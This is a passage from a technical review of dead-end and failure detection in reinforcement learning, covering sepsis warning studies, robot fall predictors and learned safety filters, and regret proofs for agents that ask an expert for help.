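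Some of the 10-hour lead must come from this greater sensitivity, because a detector that raises more flags will usually also raise them sooner. The flags came earlier by a similar margin in survivors. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show how much of the lead comes from better prediction, but the 10-hour average does not adjust for differences in that rate.

### What the records cannot show

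No one can tell from a record whether a patient who died could have been saved. The researchers could check their detectors against true dead ends only in LifeGate, a small grid with a zone from which the agent always drifts to its death. There, the distributional method flagged the zone an average of three steps earlier than the original method. In the hospital data, they could check only whether flagged patients died more often, but flagged patients would also die more often if a detector picked out severe but treatable illness.

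The severity of a patient's illness also affects which treatment they get. Suppose a high dose lowers mortality from 60% to 50% in frail patients and from 10% to 5% in robust ones. Doctors give it mostly to the frail, who make up 80% of the patients on the high dose but only 20% of those on the low dose. Mortality is then 41% on the high dose and 20% on the low dose, so the better treatment looks twice as deadly. This problem, known as confounding by severity, is common in medical data. A program can correct for it by comparing equally frail patients if the record contains everything that makes a patient frail. More records of the same kind will not help if doctors acted on something they saw at the bedside and did not write down.

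*medR* (2026) describes the same difficulty for programs that recommend treatments. A robust patient may survive poor care, and a very sick one may die despite the best care. An agent that learned only from whether patients survived agreed less with the treatment given to survivors than agents trained with other rewards did.

Decisions to stop treatment leave another gap in the data. Fatemi and colleagues count a death at the last recorded point of care, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. The notes they published on three patients who died all mention a possible or planned move to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. Such a death may follow a judgement that the patient could not recover, but it does not show that death was unavoidable.

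Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether this gap can mislead programs that recommend treatments. They changed only patients' recorded levels of lactate, a substance that rises in septic shock. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. A model that received the patient's earlier doses as input instead reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, while a model that did not receive them increased it by about 10%.

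Ren and Liao suspect that the first model had copied the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. They could not confirm this because the database doesn't label comfort care, and the two models also differed in how they were trained. They did not test dead-end detectors, but the states in dead-end discovery also include earlier treatments. A detector could therefore learn to treat a falling dose as a sign of approaching death, even when the dose fell because of a decision to stop treatment.

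The largest gap is that nobody has tested whether acting on a flag helps patients. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* separates the problem of recognising a deteriorating patient from that of responding well, and the evidence for dead-end discovery covers only recognition. A flag could even do harm if staff take it to mean that a patient is beyond help and reduce treatment. The patient may then die, and the warning will look correct in the record. Fatemi and colleagues say no one should use their method in isolation to deny a patient treatment.

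As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of either method at another hospital or a prospective test on newly admitted patients. Killian and colleagues used a newer database, but it comes from the same Boston hospital, and they retrained both methods on it. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) considered it unclear whether emergency departments even collect adequate data for such models. Prospective studies are rare across the field. A 2021 review cited in *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* found 494 studies of artificial intelligence in intensive care, only 18 of them prospective.

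A hospital could first test a detector's predictions on new patients without showing the flags to staff, so the test would not affect care. To find out whether the flags save lives, researchers would then have to compare patients whose doctors see the flags with similar patients whose doctors do not.

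## Failure prediction on robots

Researchers can connect a robot's warning directly to an intervention and test whether the intervention helps, which nobody has yet done with the hospital flags. However, a walking robot that has begun to tip keeps tipping while its computer works out a response. A robot's movements are also continuous, so there is no short list of other actions to try when a detector rejects one. Many detectors work only from camera images, and recorded failures are scarce because each one can damage the robot.

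### Falls that a robot can no longer prevent

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a fall predictor for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It is meant to warn only when a fall has become unavoidable, so it detects dead ends. A second policy then takes over and turns the body so that the robot lands on its sturdy parts instead of its head or hands. Even a late warning is useful because the aim is to limit the damage.

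Real falls are scarce, so the researchers simulated 81,920 runs with pushes, slips, sensor noise and control delays. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. They excluded the part in between from training because nobody knows exactly when a fall becomes unavoidable. The table shows how the length of the part labelled as falling affected the predictor in simulation. In the last row, they excluded nothing and labelled the whole final third as falling.

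| Stretch labelled as falling | False alarms (share of stable states) | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Final third | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

The labels depend on the time to impact, not on whether the robot could still have recovered, so an early warning may interrupt a recovery. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% means nearly two false alarms a minute. But the simulated runs contained many more disturbances than ordinary walking, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

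On the real robot, gentle pushes caused no false alarms, but the paper does not give the number of pushes. The falling policy reduced the peak impulse by 22% compared with letting the joints go slack with damping. In simulation, it reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with continuing to walk. The falling policy still worked with a different gait, but Meng and colleagues had to retrain the predictor.

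### Earlier warnings for a four-legged robot

A warning can prevent a robot from falling only if it comes while the robot can still recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains a safety critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure for the next H time steps. Five networks each make this prediction, and the critic averages the most pessimistic predictions.

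Instead of searching for a substitute action, the program adjusts the one the policy proposed. It calculates the direction a in which a change to the motor commands would raise the predicted safety fastest. It then requires a·u ≥ c, where u is the command and c is set to stop the predicted safety from dropping too quickly. If the proposed command u₀ falls short, the program changes it to

u = u₀ + a(c − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ),

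where σ measures how much the five networks disagree and λ is a constant. Suppose there is a single motor, with a = 2, c = 1 and u₀ = 0.3, and the networks agree. The shortfall is 0.4, so the command rises to 0.3 + 2 × 0.4/4 = 0.5, which just meets the requirement. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, but only slightly with the paper's λ of 1,000 unless a is small.

The researchers trained a version of the SafeFall predictor for the same robot and compared it with this critic. They tested both on predicting failures under random pushes, entirely in simulation.

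| Terrain | Detector | Steps of warning | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Receding-horizon critic | 30.0 | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Flat | SafeFall predictor | 12.1 | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Uneven | Receding-horizon critic | 24.8 | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| Uneven | SafeFall predictor | 16.8 | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The paper calls missed failures "false positives", as Keswani and colleagues do. At 50 steps per second, the critic gave about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 seconds for the SafeFall predictor. The critic also missed fewer failures but raised more than four times as many false alarms.

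Some of the extra warning time may therefore come from greater sensitivity, as with the earlier flags for sepsis. The researchers trained the SafeFall predictor with only the last 0.1 seconds labelled as falling, the setting that gave the shortest warning in the original tests. Labelling a longer period might have narrowed the gap in warning time. The SafeFall predictor was also not designed to warn while the robot could still recover.

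The error rates are uncertain because they cover only the last five steps of an episode and do not match the accuracy the paper reports. A detector with 8.0% misses and 7.4% false alarms should be right about 92% of the time, but the critic's reported accuracy on flat ground is 61.6%.

The paper recommends a horizon H of 25 steps, or half a second, as a compromise, because a critic with a horizon of 50 steps intervened too often in unfamiliar conditions. The average warning on flat ground was 30 steps, longer than the recommended horizon, so many warnings must have come at steps that the training labels would count as safe.

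The researchers used each detector to correct the robot's actions. When the robot was pushed, the critic kept it upright more often than the other detector did. The two detectors did about equally well when there was random noise in the actions.

### Recognising a failure and predicting one

When a robot arm handling objects is about to make a bad movement, the current image can still look normal. *ReAP* therefore uses two scores. The first, from a detector, measures how much the current image resembles a failure, such as a tipped-over mug. The second comes from a predictor, which uses the current image and the robot's upcoming actions to estimate how the detector would represent the scene up to ten steps ahead, then scores that estimate in the same way. The program raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

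The researchers checked whether the predictor uses the proposed actions by replacing them with actions from another run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that get an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, the paper does not measure whether the predictor can rank possible actions in the same state.

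Both parts learn only from whether each run succeeded or failed, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong. Every step of a successful run has a risk target of 0. In a failed run of T steps, the target at step t is t/(T − 1), which rises linearly from 0 to 1.

This target rises steadily from the first step of a failed run, as if danger did too, regardless of when the mistake happened. In a failed run of 501 steps, the target is only 0.1 at step 50, even if the robot knocks over a cup then, and already 0.8 at step 400, even if the robot's only mistake comes at step 450. The resulting score is also not a probability of failure. If a certain view always appears a fifth of the way through a run, and half of those runs fail, its average target is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, although the probability of failure is 0.5. The program partly compensates by setting its thresholds from the scores of other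 successful runs.

The rising target leads to earlier alarms. When the researchers gave every step of a failed run a target of 1, the detector raised its first alarm 95% of the way through a failed run on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. With the rising target, it raised its first alarm 45% of the way through, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.669 to 0.744. For another detector, the rising target also led to earlier alarms but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687.

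The next table gives results from simulated household tasks with two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. The figures are averages over five threshold settings. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught.

| Robot policy | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average lead over the start of the failure |
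|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8.1% of the run, or about 43 steps |
| π0 | 78% | 5% | 4.5% of the run, or about 24 steps |

The lead times cover only the failures that ReAP caught, and a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. The lead times also don't show whether the robot could still have recovered when the alarm came. Most of these failures were probably not catastrophes, since a run also counts as failed if the robot doesn't finish the task.

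At one threshold setting, ReAP caught 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failures. The predictor's and detector's scores both crossed their thresholds in 41 of these, only the predictor's in 17, and only the detector's in 4. Requiring both to cross would have reduced the false alarms from 21 to 6 in 75 successful runs, but it would also have missed the 21 failures that only one of them caught. With π0, only the detector caught nine of the failures, and only the predictor caught four.

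The researchers also ran ReAP on a real robot with two arms. In 40 test runs per task, its balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.800 for picking up cubes and 0.900 for stacking plates. The monitors for cubes and plates learned from only about 40 runs each. ReAP was fast enough for the robot, as the detector took about 10 milliseconds and the predictor added 14 to the policy's 67. But the robot kept going after an alarm, so these tests do not show that a warning would have prevented a failure.

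ReAP also did worse on new tasks. In simulation, the researchers left three of ten tasks out of training and used runs from those tasks only to set thresholds. Balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.770 when training included all ten.

### Safety filters built on a learned world model

A world model lets a robot check an action before taking it. For camera images, the model first compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state, z, and then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on recorded failures, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Leaving out discounting, the filter learns a safety value

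V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum runs over the available actions. V(z) is the worst moment still to come if the robot acts as safely as possible, much like the hazard estimate in FOCAL. If the current state has ℓ(z) = 0.8 but the best action leads to a value of −0.2, then V(z) = −0.2, and the state is a dead end according to the model.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes the action with the highest safety value. The filter can work with any task policy, or with a person steering the robot.

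All of this depends on the world model being right. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of the forbidden areas. When they simulated a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

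### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, counts a predicted step as a failure if the model knows too little about it. The program measures the ensemble disagreement u about the next latent state, leaving out the part due to ordinary randomness. It replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive constant. Suppose ℓ(z) = 0.6, ε = 1, κ = 1 and u = 1.4. The result is −0.4, so the state counts as a failure although the classifier rates it as safe. The safety value then also drops in states from which the robot could not avoid unfamiliar territory.

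The program sets ε using recorded runs that the world model did not train on, so that most steps of most ordinary runs stay below it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that misses are rare. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but only 43% when ε was 0.3 higher.

Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They used 3,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe, as training data and tested each method on 1,000 runs. LatentSafe is the same kind of filter as UNISafe but lacks the rule about unfamiliar states.

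| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had half as many failures as the unfiltered robot, but it overrode more than a third of the steps. With the cruder measure, which also counts ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge, the arm failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished.

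Detecting novelty also did not remove the need for examples of failure. A filter that learned only from successful runs, and treated everything else as unfamiliar, still failed in 28% of cases.

The researchers tested UNISafe and LatentSafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe, although the paper shows the rates only in a chart. Because the test used only known failures, it could not measure how often UNISafe interrupts safe play.

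### Measuring the model's error instead

Like other detectors based on ensemble disagreement, UNISafe can miss errors that all its networks share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. The world model's training data did not include the zone, but the networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

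Cao and Bansal therefore compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The distance between them is the model's error. From recent errors, the program estimates a radius q around the next prediction ẑ, and it uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When the model predicts well, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. As its prediction errors grow, the filter also accounts for worse outcomes and intervenes sooner.

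The radius is a percentile of the past errors, and the program adjusts this percentile as it runs. In the tests, the aim was for about 20% of errors to exceed the radius. The program starts at the 80th percentile, then moves up four points after an error outside the radius and down one point after an error inside it. A fixed upper limit stops the filter from considering states too far from the prediction.

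Cao and Bansal compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then made the world model less accurate by feeding it old images or changing the length of its time step. In these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe.

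They suspect that UNISafe stalled because its networks often disagree in a task with so many kinds of contact. UNISafe treats each disagreement as a failure, so the fallback policy keeps taking over and the arm never returns to its task. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished as the model got worse, because the task policy had not learned to resume after an interruption. Stalling is usually harmless for an arm, and the vase stays upright, but it would be more dangerous for a robot that has to keep moving to stay balanced.

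In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs in all. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, while the other two prevented hardly any. When the world model received images ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

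As in the Jenga test, the robot replayed fixed sequences of actions instead of responding to its new position after an intervention. The hardware results therefore don't show whether either filter would stall a real robot.

The new filter's guarantee is loose and covers the model's errors, not the robot's failures. With the settings from the vase task, in at least 95% of runs of T steps, at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the errors exceed the radius. For 100 steps, that allows 47%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the upper limit, and they may not once the filter starts to intervene. The filter can widen its radius only after evidence of an error, so it may react too late if the first wrong prediction comes just before the failure.

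## Proofs about dead ends and asking an expert

The robot tests measure how often particular detectors fail. Proofs can address more generally the conditions under which any agent could learn without making a fatal mistake. An agent that knows nothing in advance and has nobody to ask can't be sure of doing so. With an expert to ask, it can come close, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions about the expert and about how the agent decides when to ask.

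### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Trying an untried action could trap the agent in Hell, but avoiding it could mean missing Heaven.

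*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version with two possible environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a dead end where every later reward is 0. In the second, a and b swap roles. Any agent takes a first with some probability p. Over T steps, its expected loss is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so it is about T/2 or more in at least one. Experience doesn't help, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by taking one of the two actions.

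Theorists call this loss **regret**, the difference between the total reward of a comparison policy and that of the agent. An agent counts as learning if its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If regret is √T, the average regret per step is 0.01 when T is 10,000 and 0.001 when T is a million. In Kosoy's example, regret is proportional to T, so the average per step never shrinks.

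Most proofs about reinforcement learning avoid the problem of dead ends by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent with a policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every dead end they encounter. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) makes the same criticism and proves that sublinear regret is impossible if actions can have unrestricted lasting effects and each policy is judged on the states it would have reached.

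*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments that made a trap gradually harder to leave. The experiments tested several methods for learning without resets, including some designed for safety. All of these methods ended up in the trap more and more often, while agents that were allowed resets kept learning. Policies trained to bring the agent back worked for small deviations but failed once the forces in the trap exceeded what the agent could exert.

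An agent without an expert may still be able to decline to act, though this helps only where doing nothing is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives an algorithm for this case that achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. It also proves two impossibility results on how much caution is needed.

### Delegative learning

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent pass individual decisions to an expert. The agent sees which action the expert takes and what happens next, then decides whether to choose the following action itself.

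The expert has to be "sane", an assumption from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). In every state, a sane expert takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some small ε, and never takes an action that lowers the reward still achievable in the long run. Such an expert can be mediocre, and if no action lowers that reward, even one that acts at random qualifies. But the second condition is stricter than avoiding catastrophes, because it also rules out an action that permanently lowers the achievable reward from 1 to 0.99 per step.

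The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the expert behaves. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether the expert would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because a sane expert never takes an unsafe one. If not, the agent delegates the choice of action to the expert.

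In the two-action example, the expert always takes a in the first environment and b in the second. Neither action passes the check under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the expert takes a, the agent can rule out the second environment after asking once, and it can avoid the dead end by taking a from then on.

The 2019 paper discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so the agent in effect plans over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows at most in proportion to the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations roughly in proportion to its 1/4 power. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its expert.

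The bound also has a large constant factor. One example has ten hypotheses, four actions, an expert that takes an optimal action at least 10% of the time, and non-fatal mistakes that lose about one step's reward. Even if an unspecified constant in the theorem equals 1, the bound in this example is uninformative for horizons shorter than about 64 million steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies this minimum horizon by more than 64.

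The agent can still enter a dead end. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and unlucky observations might make it discard the true one. It could then approve an action that the expert would never take. A lower threshold makes this less likely but retains more hypotheses, so the agent has to delegate more often. The threshold therefore depends on the horizon, and the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

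Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. In *New paper* (2019), its announcement of the paper, MIRI acknowledges that the models rest on many unrealistic assumptions. It also mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the expert could not mitigate alone.

### Whether the agent has to know which states are risky

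Kosoy's first post on the subject, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), covers a harder case in which the agent doesn't see the rewards either. The expert there is only approximately rational and may take a fatal action, but the probability must shrink as the horizon t grows.

In the comments, a reader asked whether the agent's prior (the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any data) must then include information about which states might be risky. The reader argued that if any state might contain an action with infinitely negative value, the agent would always be better off asking. The reader also mentioned a recent paper by Owain Evans on teaching an agent to detect risky states, probably *Trial without Error*, which Evans wrote with Saunders and colleagues on human-trained blockers.

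Kosoy replied that the prior only has to consist of a countable set of hypotheses, with the expert rational enough under each of them, and does not have to mark risky states. The framework also has no infinitely negative values, because the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent loses a fixed share of that total in a dead end, so it can accept a small chance of entering one as long as this chance tends to zero as the horizon grows.

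Kosoy's example has three actions. Action 0 leads to a dead end, action 1 earns nothing, and action 2 earns 1. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it considers all six possible orders. An expert that takes actions 1 and 2 about equally often earns only about half the possible reward, and so would an agent that always delegated. Kosoy's agent delegates at first, observes which action the expert takes most often, and repeats that action from then on. Over a horizon of t steps, the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3). Leaving out constant factors, that is 10,000 delegations in a million steps, or 1% of the steps.

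The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two kinds of loss. Each delegation loses about 1/β, where β measures how rational the expert is. The agent acts alone only if it expects to lose less than t^(−1/x)/β by doing so, where x sets how cautious it is. Over about t steps, these losses add up to t^(1−1/x)/β. The agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times, for a loss of t^(2/x)/β. The two losses are equal when x = 3, at t^(2/3)/β. For the total loss to tend to zero, β has to grow faster than t^(2/3), so the expert must become more reliable as the horizon gets longer.

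The agent therefore needs no list of risky states, but it does need to learn about them from the expert's choices. It can interpret those choices only because its hypotheses include a correct description of how the expert behaves. The post concedes that the expert must, in a sense, know the true environment, and calls this unrealistic, but argues that some such knowledge is unavoidable. If an action is fatal in one environment and necessary for success in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, the agent needs another source of knowledge about which one it is in. In an extension to experts with uncertain beliefs, the agent learns to act as well as those beliefs allow, so it can share the expert's mistakes about what is dangerous.

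### Why asking occasionally is not enough in general

It is hard to write a list of hypotheses that includes the truth for a complicated environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) instead assumes that an agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

In their model, each step has a probability of passing without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Regret is the expert's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's, so the total loss has to tend to zero, not just the average loss per step. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the expert's answers.

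Their assumption, **local generalisation**, limits how much the agent can lose by copying the expert's action from a similar situation. Let π(x) be the expert's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) the probability that action y causes no catastrophe there. Then, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. Suppose a doctor judges X-rays by the size of a spot, and L is 0.1 per millimetre. Treating a 3.1 mm spot as the doctor treated a 3.0 mm spot then raises the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.01.

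Plaut and colleagues first prove that this assumption is not enough. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger highest in the middle. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from the expert's answer in one, so it has to guess wherever it has not asked.

Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the risks add up. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It guesses in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in about half of them, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the expert would certainly have avoided one.

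Plaut and colleagues show that the same happens to any agent whose share of steps spent asking tends to zero, by choosing the number of sections to suit the agent. In the worst case, an agent either asks on some fixed share of all steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

### When an agent can stop asking

The proof works because the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with a new and unrelated answer in every section. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the agent knows a learnable class of policies that includes the expert's. The class is learnable if its VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension instead. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to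 make when the learner sees the right answer after every guess.

The algorithm gives every policy in the class a weight and picks one at random according to the weights. It then finds the nearest situation in which it asked the expert and the expert took the action that this policy proposes. The agent takes the action if that situation is close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks the expert. It also occasionally asks at random and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.

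The algorithm's weights keep wrong actions rare, and its distance check ensures that each one carries little risk. Multiplying these two limits gives a bound on the total risk. When a single number describes each situation, the regret over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) log T, and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^(5/6) log T. For a million steps, T^(5/6) is 100,000, or one question every ten steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

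Unlike ordinary novelty detection, the distance check depends on whether the expert has taken the same action nearby, so passing a cell beside the lava many times does not make a move towards the lava acceptable. If the expert has taken an action nearby, local generalisation limits how dangerous that action can be.

The assumption is a strong one where danger begins abruptly. Moving towards the lava is safe from two cells away but fatal from one. If the agent copied the expert's move from the safe cell when it was in the cell next to the lava, its chance of survival would fall from 1 to 0, so L has to be at least 1 per cell. A useful distance threshold must then be shorter than one cell, so the agent has to ask again in every new cell. The X-ray example has the same difficulty if the risk jumps at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place spots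 on either side of the limit far apart. That is true, but whoever constructs this description must already know where the danger begins.

### Irreversible environments with infinitely many states

The 2025 paper covers only safety and leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward where its actions permanently change its situation. Plaut and colleagues answer this question in the 2026 paper. They start the agent and the expert in the same state and compare the rewards each earns on its own path. If the expert goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, almost the maximum.

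Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states, so over a long enough horizon the agent could ask about every one. The new proof allows infinitely many and is built from three steps:

- An algorithm that learns from an answer at every step also works, with more mistakes, if it gets answers only at random times.
- The agent additionally asks whenever the expert has not taken the proposed action in a similar state, which limits the cost of each mistake.
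- Any algorithm that avoids catastrophes in this way also earns nearly as much as the expert. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the safety problem.

The last step depends on the algorithm working for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, because an agent that had to be safe under only one definition could stand still and earn nothing. Under one such definition, it is a catastrophe to move to a state less favourable than those the expert's action would lead to. An agent that is safe under all these definitions has to stay close to the expert's path, so it earns a similar reward.

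Both regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and a logarithm in the regret, where n is the number of dimensions (how many numbers describe a state). For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks about 32,000 questions at random times, which keeps mistakes to around 32. It treats states as similar if they are less than 0.001 apart, so each mistake adds at most 0.001L to the loss. The total loss is about 0.032L in the safety problem, or up to 32,000L in reward.

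With more dimensions, the agent needs far more answers to have one near every state it might visit. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bound grows with n.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
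| 64 | 90% | 10¹³⁰ |

The last row matches the size of the patient states that Fatemi and colleagues used for sepsis. If an agent with states of that size needed as many questions as the bound allows, it would in practice never stop asking the expert. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the agent need not cover the whole space with questions.

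Irreversibility is not the main cause of this slow rate. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it covers only environments in which the agent can recover from every error. The expert's help compensates for the agent's inability to recover from some errors, but does not reduce the number of states the agent has to learn about.

Unlike Kosoy's result, this result needs no list of hypotheses, but its guarantee is weaker. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre expert, while this agent only approaches the expert's reward. This agent also needs a perfect measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this measure to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has.

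### Pessimism about events that have never happened

We can define an unfamiliar situation using a distance measure, or as one in which something happens for the first time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the second definition for an agent that considers a countable set of world-models (possible descriptions of its environment).

The agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 85%. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the models it kept. Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so the agent keeps the first two. One policy would earn 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while another would earn 0.5 and 0.4. The agent follows the second policy because its worst case is 0.4,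 compared with 0.1 for the first.

A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn, so this one sometimes lets an expert act. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the expert at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the expert would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case performance by more than a random margin, the agent delegates to the expert. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the expert and that the probability of delegating tends to zero. They also prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class. The designers do not have to specify which event they fear.

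### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. Its agent averages over all its models instead of looking for the worst case among several. The agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, according to its prior, could lose a lot.

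The agent calculates the expected average of its future rewards, with later ones discounted. If this value is −1 or lower, an expert takes the next action. Suppose the agent assigns a probability p to receiving −L forever. The best it can otherwise expect is 1, so its value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1), so a larger L makes the agent more cautious. With L = 99, the agent hands over when the chance of the worst outcome is at least 2%, and with L = 999, it hands over when the chance is at least 0.2%.

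New events lower the value because the prior includes every environment that a computer program can simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. For any event E that has never occurred, some program behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Experience cannot rule this program out before E occurs. Each extra bit needed to describe E halves the program's weight relative to the true environment.

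This leads to the safety theorem. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E from the history of actions, observations and rewards. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

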